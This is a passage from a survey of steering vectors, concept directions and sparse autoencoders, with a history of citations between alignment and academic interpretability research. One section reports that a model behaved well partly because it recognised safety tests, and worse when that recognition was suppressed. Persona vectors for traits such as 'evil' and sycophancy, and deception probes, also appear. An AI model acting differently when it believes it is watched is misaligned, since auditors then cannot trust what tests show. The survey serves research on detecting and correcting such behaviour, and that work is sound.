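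### Contrast pairs and relative CAVs

A steering vector made from contrast pairs closely resembles a relative CAV, such as Kim and colleagues' vector from black hair to brown. Both contrast examples of a concept with examples of a chosen alternative, so whatever the two sets have in common cancels out.

The average of the differences *a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻ equals the average of all *a*ᵢ⁺ minus the average of all *a*ᵢ⁻, so shuffling the pairs gives the same vector. Pairs help because the examples on the two sides can be matched. Suppose the topic of a text adds noise with a variance of 1 to a unit's activation. With 50 unrelated texts on each side, the noise in the difference of means has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, so the typical error is 0.2. If the two texts in each pair share a topic, and the topic affects both equally, this error is zero even with a single pair.

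Such pairs are easy to make with text, where one can change a word and leave everything else alone. It is much harder to find two photographs that differ only in whether a shirt is striped or plain.

Contrast pairs also share a limitation with relative CAVs. If adding "Love" minus "Hate" makes a text kinder, the result alone doesn't show whether the vector added love or removed hate. Some properties also can't change without others changing too. Instructions to lie and instructions to be honest differ in more than honesty, as later tests of deception probes showed.

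### Templates and principal components

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in a project led from the Center for AI Safety, broadened this line of work and gave it one of its names with *Representation Engineering*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its neurons and their connections. The team proposed instead to start from whole patterns of activation and to study both how to read concepts from them and how to control them.

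In representation engineering, researchers read a concept such as honesty by putting statements into two templates, one that tells the model to be honest and one that tells it to be dishonest. They record the activations for each and subtract one set from the other. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences, rather than averaging them, to find the direction along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

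PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the direction the researchers are looking for. If two differences are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so PCA would return the noise in unit 2. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. The vectors are then (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5), with an average of (0, 0.5). Subtracting that leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and PCA returns the correct direction, (1, 0). They call the result a *reading vector*. Its sign is arbitrary, so they still need a few labelled examples to decide which end means "honest".

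To control the model, the team compared four methods on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, using chat versions of Llama 2:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Small trained adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.1 points, from 35.9% to 54.0%, comes from the *contrast vector*, which is computed for each question and is not a fixed concept direction. The method runs the model once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then adds the difference between the activations. This takes more than three times the usual computation. The reading vector, which is much closer to a CAV, gained 6.5 points on the larger model and 3.1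 on the smaller one. The adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to imitate the contrast vector's effect without the additional runs.

These models are long out of date, so the comparisons between directions are now more relevant than the 2023 scores. Zou and colleagues looked for a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is for the person in it. Logistic regression found the direction that best distinguished the situations, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall when the team also tested steering and removal.

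This result is the third independent sign, after those of Pahde's and Li's teams, that the best direction for detecting a concept can be poor for changing it. But the steering test was rather loose. The team judged the model's continuations with a sentiment classifier, so a vector that only made the text more cheerful would have passed.

### AxBench

By 2024 researchers had many ways to find a steering vector, but they had mostly tested them on different models and concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on the same 500 concepts in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark has two tasks. In *concept detection*, a method has to recognise texts that contain a concept. In *steering*, it has to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

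A judge model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the final score is 0, so a model can't score above 0 by only repeating the concept.

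| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The difference of means detected concepts very well, far better than SAE features did. But asking the model to include the concept steered it several times better than either method. Increasing the steering strength did not fix this, because it made the models follow their instructions less well.

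The result weakens the case for replacing prompts with vectors, but the task suits prompting particularly well, because developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks and mentioning a topic is easy to ask for. Prompting is less useful for studying a property that a model might conceal, or for finding out what a direction does. The large gap between the two scores for the difference of means also shows that a vector can detect a concept almost perfectly and still be a weak means of producing it.

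### In defence of sparse autoencoders

The poor results for SAEs could be due to the features themselves or to how researchers choose and label them. AxBench took its concepts from existing labels that a language model had written for SAE features, based on each feature's strongest activations. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will produce something other than the labeled concept, and the SAE will get a low score even if another of its features represents the concept well.

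Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by using labelled data to select and relabel SAE features. They came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of additional weights. They call their work a partial rebuttal, which is fair, since the improvement is large but they do not claim to beat prompting. Their method also loses one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they don't need labelled data, and anyone with labelled examples of a concept could compute a difference of means directly.

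Other work supports the view that the choice of feature matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection criterion on three language models. Among the selected features, those that were easier to interpret were no better for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports further gains from combining several similar features.

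These results make SAEs more competitive, but they weaken the original reason for using them, which was the hope that researchers could look up a feature by its description and turn it up or down. If the most useful features are not the most understandable ones, and several have to be adjusted together, an SAE is mainly another source of candidate directions.

### What steering costs

Panickssery and colleagues reported that steering did little damage to Llama 2's general knowledge. The model's score on MMLU was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gave contrastive activation addition a harder test, using the same seven behaviours on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

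For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three standard benchmarks by more than a set number of percentage points. He then kept that strength fixed and tested it on new questions. A setting passed only if the behaviour still changed as intended and the losses stayed within the limit.

| Permitted loss | Settings with a usable strength, of 56 | Passed on new questions |
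|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

With the allowed loss set at one point, only 9 of the 56 settings passed as both steering effectively and staying within the limit. Some of the failures may be due to limited data, because Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within the limit, and a one-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions. With a limit of three points, most settings passed.

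The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors computed after randomly swapping the two sides of each contrast pair. The swap serves the same purpose as the random concept pictures Kim and colleagues used with TCAV, since it shows what the procedure returns when the labels are meaningless.

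Staying within the limits on three benchmarks did not protect other abilities. At the three-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than the individual results.

For free-text answers, a judge model rated how much each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, with ratings of 1.35 when the vector was subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when it was added. For hallucination, the unsteered models scored 1.86, and steering in either direction raised the rating to about 2.08. If the effect were linear, steering in opposite directions would have moved the rating in opposite directions. A likely explanation is that any strong steering makes a model somewhat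 less accurate, and that this outweighed the effect of the concept. The difference is small, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones. But someone who tested the "less hallucination" vector only on multiple-choice questions would have thought that it worked.

### Persona vectors

Researchers have also used steering vectors to track how training changes a model. In *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for these vectors. A user names and briefly describes a trait, such as "evil", "sycophancy" or "hallucination". A language model then writes system prompts that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and questions that might bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations for the two sets of answers.

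Fine-tuning on flawed data, such as wrong solutions to math problems, moved the models' activations along these vectors. The larger the shift, the more strongly the models later showed the trait. Developers could therefore use the vectors to detect unwanted changes or to find troublesome training examples before fine-tuning.

The study also tried two ways of countering the change. Subtracting the vector after training weakened the trait but also harmed general ability. Adding it during training worked better, because training changes a model's weights only as far as needed to fit the data. If the added vector already supplies the "evil" part of the answers, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the trait largely disappears when the developers remove the vector.

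The method shares a weakness with all contrasts based on instructions. A model told to be evil is playing a role, so the resulting vector may represent the role-play as much as the trait. The link between the vector and changes during training makes this less of a worry, because the models in that experiment were not told to play a role.

### Steering as a test before release

AxBench compared methods by how well they produce a requested concept. Safety auditors instead want to know how a model would behave if it didn't recognise that it was being tested, because that recognition may be why it behaves well. They can't find out by prompting, since telling a model that a scenario is real may make it more suspicious.

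Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report released with the model, describes the use of steering in safety testing. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers identified directions associated with artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them, and repeated some of the safety tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse.

This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, which auditors could not have learned by reading its ordinary answers. But suppressing these directions may also have weakened its general ability to notice that something is suspicious, which could make it worse at recognising harmful requests. To separate the two effects, auditors need directions that affect the recognition of tests and little else, and they need to compare the results with those of equally large changes along other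 directions.

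## The record of citations, shared authors and renamed ideas

Steering vectors and relative CAVs are very similar, but two groups can easily arrive at the same subtraction independently. Finding out whether alignment researchers borrowed their methods therefore requires checking what they cited and whom they worked with. Researchers have also argued publicly about who reinvented what.

### Four papers and their references

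Four papers from 2022 and 2023 introduced many of the ways alignment researchers now use directions in language models. The table shows whether and where each paper cites the earlier work on concepts and probes.

| Paper | Network dissection | TCAV | Alain and Bengio's probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (contrast-consistent search) | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues (Inference-Time Intervention) | Not where they introduce the method | Not where they introduce the method | Yes, where they introduce the method |
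| Turner and colleagues (activation addition) | No | No | Yes, in the discussion |
| Zou and colleagues (representation engineering) | Yes, in related work | Yes, in related work | Yes, in related work |

Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe and treat logistic regression on labelled activations as the ceiling for their method. Yet they cite neither Alain and Bengio nor Hewitt and Liang, and their related work section covers prompting and ways to make models truthful. This is probably because the linear probe was so standard by 2022 that researchers could use one without citing anyone. They link their problem to alignment research by comparing it to the one in a 2022 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which asks how to extract a model's knowledge when people cannot check its answers.

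Li and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio where they introduce their probes. One of the directions they try is the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, which is the definition of a CAV, but they do not cite TCAV for it. They explain the vector in a different way, as one step of gradient descent that makes the probe more likely to classify an activation as truthful. The two descriptions agree. For a probe with the output *p* = σ(*w·h* + *b*), the gradient of log *p* with respect to the activations *h* is

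(1 − *p*)*w*

If *w* is (1, 1) and *p* is 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which points the same way as the CAV. Someone who only wants to change activations to satisfy a linear classifier will therefore end up with a CAV, even if they have never heard of TCAV.

Li's team and Turner's team could both have reached steering without TCAV, through well-known work in language research. Both name the Plug and Play Language Model of 2020 as a forerunner. It used a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, to adjust a language model's activations while the model was writing.

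Turner and colleagues take the term "steering vector" from a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, who found each vector by gradient descent. They credit the idea of computing a vector by subtraction to word arithmetic and to image generators in which a "smile" vector makes a face smile. They mention Alain and Bengio only later, as evidence that language models represent some features as directions. This account seems fair, since activation addition trains no classifier and computes no gradient, and so has more in common with smile vectors than with TCAV. It drew on computer vision research into generating images, not explaining classifiers.

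### "No analogue in machine learning"

Zou and colleagues have the fullest references of the four and make the strongest claim to novelty. They associate mechanistic interpretability with the "Sherringtonian" view in neuroscience, which explains thought through connections between individual neurons. They base representation engineering on the "Hopfieldian" view, which explains thought through patterns of activity across populations of neurons and which they say "currently has no analogue in machine learning".

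Their own related-work section makes this hard to accept. It cites Bau and colleagues for concepts in both single neurons and directions, and it cites Fong and Vedaldi, and Kim and colleagues, for concepts in directions. It also cites Szegedy and colleagues, who concluded in 2013 that the activation space, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning. Kim and colleagues had described a network's internal state as a vector space, and an interpretation as a function from that space to a space of human concepts. Apart from the vocabulary, this is very close to treating representations as the thing to explain.

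It would be easier to defend the narrower claim of a new range of applications for an existing view. The earlier studies mostly concerned image models, as Zou and colleagues point out, and none of them used the same approach for honesty, power-seeking, emotion and memorisation in language models.

The references also don't show which earlier method Zou and colleagues built on. They introduce their reading technique by comparing it to brain imaging, where a researcher designs a task, records the activity it produces and fits a model to the recordings. The closest match in method may be in another of the four papers, by Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler technique than contrast-consistent search, which takes the differences between the two activation vectors of each contrast pair and finds their top principal component. It was right 70.1% of the time, compared with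 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. The reading vector of Zou's team is also the top principal component of a set of differences. Zou and colleagues cite the Burns paper for finding representations of truth, so this step may have passed from one alignment group to another. In that case the influence of computer vision would be indirect.

### People who worked on both

The citations alone show no influence of TCAV on Inference-Time Intervention, but the two papers share two authors, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, out of seven on TCAV and five on Inference-Time Intervention. Both must have known what a CAV was when they and their colleagues tried the vector perpendicular to a probe's boundary.

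The link between TCAV's creators and Inference-Time Intervention is much better documented than the missing citation suggests. A shared author doesn't show that the idea came from that author, and the first two authors, Kenneth Li and Oam Patel, had not worked on TCAV. But Li had already worked with Wattenberg, Viégas and David Bau, the first author of *Network Dissection*, on a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. They found that the model's activations encoded the state of the board, and that editing them changed the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite that study as an earlier example of activation editing and explain how their own intervention differs from it.

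Bau's later work also connects the two literatures. After switching off units in image generators, he moved on to locating and editing facts in GPT models, in a study with Kevin Meng, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov. Belinkov has also reviewed the literature on probes. Bau later helped to organise a series of workshops on mechanistic interpretability in New England. Evan Hernandez had led the work on describing image units in sentences, and Jacob Andreas had described them with logical formulas. Both moved on to editing what language models represent, and Li's and Turner's teams cite them for that work.

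Some of the people who shaped alignment research had also contributed to TCAV. Kim and colleagues thank Chris Olah for code that generates images, and a "Christopher", presumably Olah again, for sharing early work on attributing predictions to meaningful channels. They also cite as one of their motivations work by Nicholas Carlini, who had trained linear classifiers to find concepts that were not among a network's class labels. Olah later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* with Wattenberg.

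By 2025 many of these researchers were working together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Bau and Wattenberg as authors, along with Tom McGrath from the study of AlphaZero, Jeff Wu from OpenAI's project on neuron explanations, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who led the work on a widely used deception probe. Another author is Stephen Casper, who two years earlier had accused alignment researchers of reinventing other people's work.

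### The charge of reinvention

Casper made the accusation in a 2023 series of posts about interpretability research in AI safety. He argued that a small, closely connected community had too little contact with the wider field, and that its senior members often told newcomers to start projects instead of reading. As a result, he said, the community kept reinventing and renaming existing ideas. In a survey he had co-written, only four of 21 subsections consisted largely of this community's work. That figure gives his argument some support, but it depends on how the survey divides the subject.

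His main example was the vocabulary around polysemantic units, which he considered a new name for *entanglement*. Researchers had long used that word for representations in which one unit mixes several independent properties, and had developed methods for training networks with "disentangled" representations. He also considered contrast-consistent search a form of contrastive probing under a new name. Besides the missing citations, he objected that the new terms had started a separate line of research, which he thought was repeating work and confusing newcomers.

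The charge of renaming is stronger for polysemanticity than for superposition. Suppose a layer has two units, and two features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, so the layer is entangled and its units are polysemantic. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own unit. If the same two units represent three features, which is a case of superposition, no rotation can do this because there are only two axes. "Entanglement" covers both cases, so "superposition" added a useful distinction.

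Several readers agreed with Casper. One said he had seen the same thing in research on how machines can learn human values, and another said much of the community's knowledge of causality dated from a 2008 textbook. Others objected that groups in every field use different names for the same thing, and that the slightly different perspectives can be productive. One of them said that a convincing case would identify an older paper that made the same points with very similar experiments, and that Casper had mostly compared general concepts.

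This is a good objection, but it applies more to some of these methods than to others. An earlier paper contains the identical formula for the vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary. Casper's critics had a point about superposition, since Fong and Vedaldi had already argued that concepts must share units but had not provided the later analysis.

Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that people don't see every consequence of what they already know, so a new description of an old idea can lead them to results they would have missed. The user scasper agreed that reframing can be productive but replied that it had not been in these cases. He said the reframing of polysemanticity and superposition had caused harmful "generational confusion and insularity".

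Later events support both sides. The language of superposition prompted researchers to train sparse autoencoders on large language models, which earlier researchers studying entanglement had not done. But the central idea behind those autoencoders also predates the term "superposition".

### Sparse autoencoders before 2023

SPINE applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors in 2017. *Mechanistic?* lists it among several studies that show language researchers' long-standing interest in sparse codes. K-SVD, a related algorithm from signal processing, also represents each input with a few entries from a dictionary. It alternates between choosing the entries that best reconstruct each input and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. A sparse autoencoder replaces the first step with a small network that computes the codes directly, which makes it practical for billions of activation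 vectors.

The developers of later SAEs sometimes gave credit for what they borrowed. A common version of the SAE keeps only the *k* largest codes for each input and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the codes 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. Makhzani and Frey proposed this in 2013 as the "k-sparse autoencoder", and the researchers who brought it to language models use the same name. By the definitions used here, that component is inherited. We therefore can't conclude from SPINE's early date that everyone who trained an SAE after 2023 was unaware of older work.

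### Two communities

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain in *Mechanistic?* how people studying the same models could duplicate work in this way. Researchers in language processing had been analysing the inside of neural networks since about 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018 and their own track at the field's main conference from 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision, and Olah chose the name to distinguish it from saliency maps. When its researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a subject that already had methods, results and a history of mistakes.

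The groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing it because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development. When language researchers did not respond on the forums, the newcomers could assume they were not interested, but many of those researchers did not know the forums existed. The reading lists in popular beginners' guides started with work from 2021 or 2022, so even a diligent student could miss the earlier literature.

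Such guides could also credit the wrong people. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, wrote one that attributed *activation patching*, which replaces activations with those from another input, to the study of facts in GPT by Meng, Bau and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had used the technique in 2020. Those two teams had arrived at it independently, although Geiger's team learned of the other paper in time to cite it. Rediscovery therefore happens within academic research too, but academic and alignment researchers took longer to notice each other's work.

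Representation engineering annoyed some language researchers. Belinkov wrote that it was important work but that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The current version of the paper by Zou and colleagues cites Belinkov's own review of probes, so his complaint about that version cannot be only about missing references. But citing earlier work is not the same as comparing new methods with it or using the controls that earlier researchers had found necessary.

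Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older language community, and some of their evidence comes from social media posts, so they give one side's account. They are fairly generous to the newcomers, whom they credit with making the field popular and attracting money to it. They simplify the role of computer vision, where saliency maps may have been the dominant method but researchers had also been studying units and directions for years. They also assign each paper to a community by its lead authors' backgrounds, so they count Inference-Time Intervention as mechanistic interpretability, which hides its connection to TCAV.

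The division was already fading when they wrote. Language researchers had begun to speak at the newcomers' meetings and to call their own work "mechanistic", partly because students and funders were looking for that word. The label is now a poor guide to where a method came from.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept-based explanation also has a branch that alignment researchers have used very little. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network has to make its prediction in two stages. The first turns an input *x* into scores *c* for a list of named concepts, and the second predicts the label *y* from those scores alone:

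*c* = *g*(*x*), *y* = *f*(*c*)

A bird classifier might first score concepts such as "striped wings" and "long beak", then predict the species from those scores. Training puts each concept in a known place, so nobody has to search for it afterwards. Someone who notices a wrong score can also correct it and have the model predict the species again.

The weakness of this design is *leakage*, where the scores carry information that their names do not mention. Suppose that four species differ in their wings and beaks, but that the only concept in the bottleneck is "striped wings":

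| Species | Striped wings | Long beak | Score for "striped wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 0.99 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.91 |
| C | no | yes | 0.09 |
| D | no | no | 0.01 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But a score near 0.91 or 0.09 also indicates a long beak, and a flexible second stage can use that to identify all four species. Training both stages together encourages this because it improves the predictions. The explanation then leaves out beak length, which is half of what the model relies on.

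Leakage can also make a correct human edit cause a wrong prediction. If a person confirms that a bird of species B has striped wings and raises the score from 0.91 to 1, the second stage will classify the bird as species A. Rounding all scores to 0 or 1 removes the hidden signal in this example, but the model can then no longer distinguish A from B or C from D, so its accuracy drops to 50% if the four species are equally common. The remedy for both problems is to add "long beak" to the list, which requires knowing that it is missing.

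None of the four alignment papers in the table uses a bottleneck, for clear reasons. Kim and colleagues had already preferred to analyse finished networks, because building interpretability into a model may cost too much for people who already have one that works well. That argument is much stronger for a large language model, which is expensive to train and has to handle far more concepts than anyone could label. Alignment researchers also worry about tendencies that nobody has thought to list.

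They have nevertheless run into leakage. The private code that had to be guarded against in natural language autoencoders is the same problem that produced the 0.91 in the bird classifier, since a written description can also carry more information than a human reader would take from it.

### What citations cannot prove

A missing citation doesn't show that researchers reinvented a method without knowing the earlier work. In the discussion of Casper's post, a reader pointed out that *causal scrubbing*, a way to test explanations of how a network computes something, resembled earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. One of the method's developers replied that the team had known that work well and considered it different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it.

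A citation doesn't prove that one method came from another. Li and colleagues cite Turner's team for earlier work on steering vectors, and Turner and colleagues cite Li's team, but they describe the two methods as independent developments. Reference lists also change between versions, so a citation in a revised paper may only show what the authors read after finishing their experiments. The October 2024 version of Turner's paper, for example, discusses representation engineering, which came after the first version.

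TCAV and activation addition also share sources. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, work on word arithmetic, and work on concept vectors in image generators. Turner's team credits the same three lines of work, though it cites different papers on image generators. The two methods could resemble each other because both drew on these sources, even if neither influenced the other. Their shared use of a difference of means is especially weak evidence of influence, since subtracting one average from another is the first thing many people would try.

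Personal connections can mislead in the same way. Carlini's classifiers helped to motivate TCAV, and in 2021 he wrote a paper on unsolved safety problems with Dan Hendrycks, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt is the last author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, and Hendrycks is the last author of the one on representation engineering. Both papers are therefore two steps away from TCAV's acknowledgements. But in a field this small, most pairs of papers could probably be connected in a similar way, so these connections are weak evidence that either paper took ideas from TCAV. The evidence for Inference-Time Intervention is stronger because TCAV's creators helped to write that paper and used the same vector in it.
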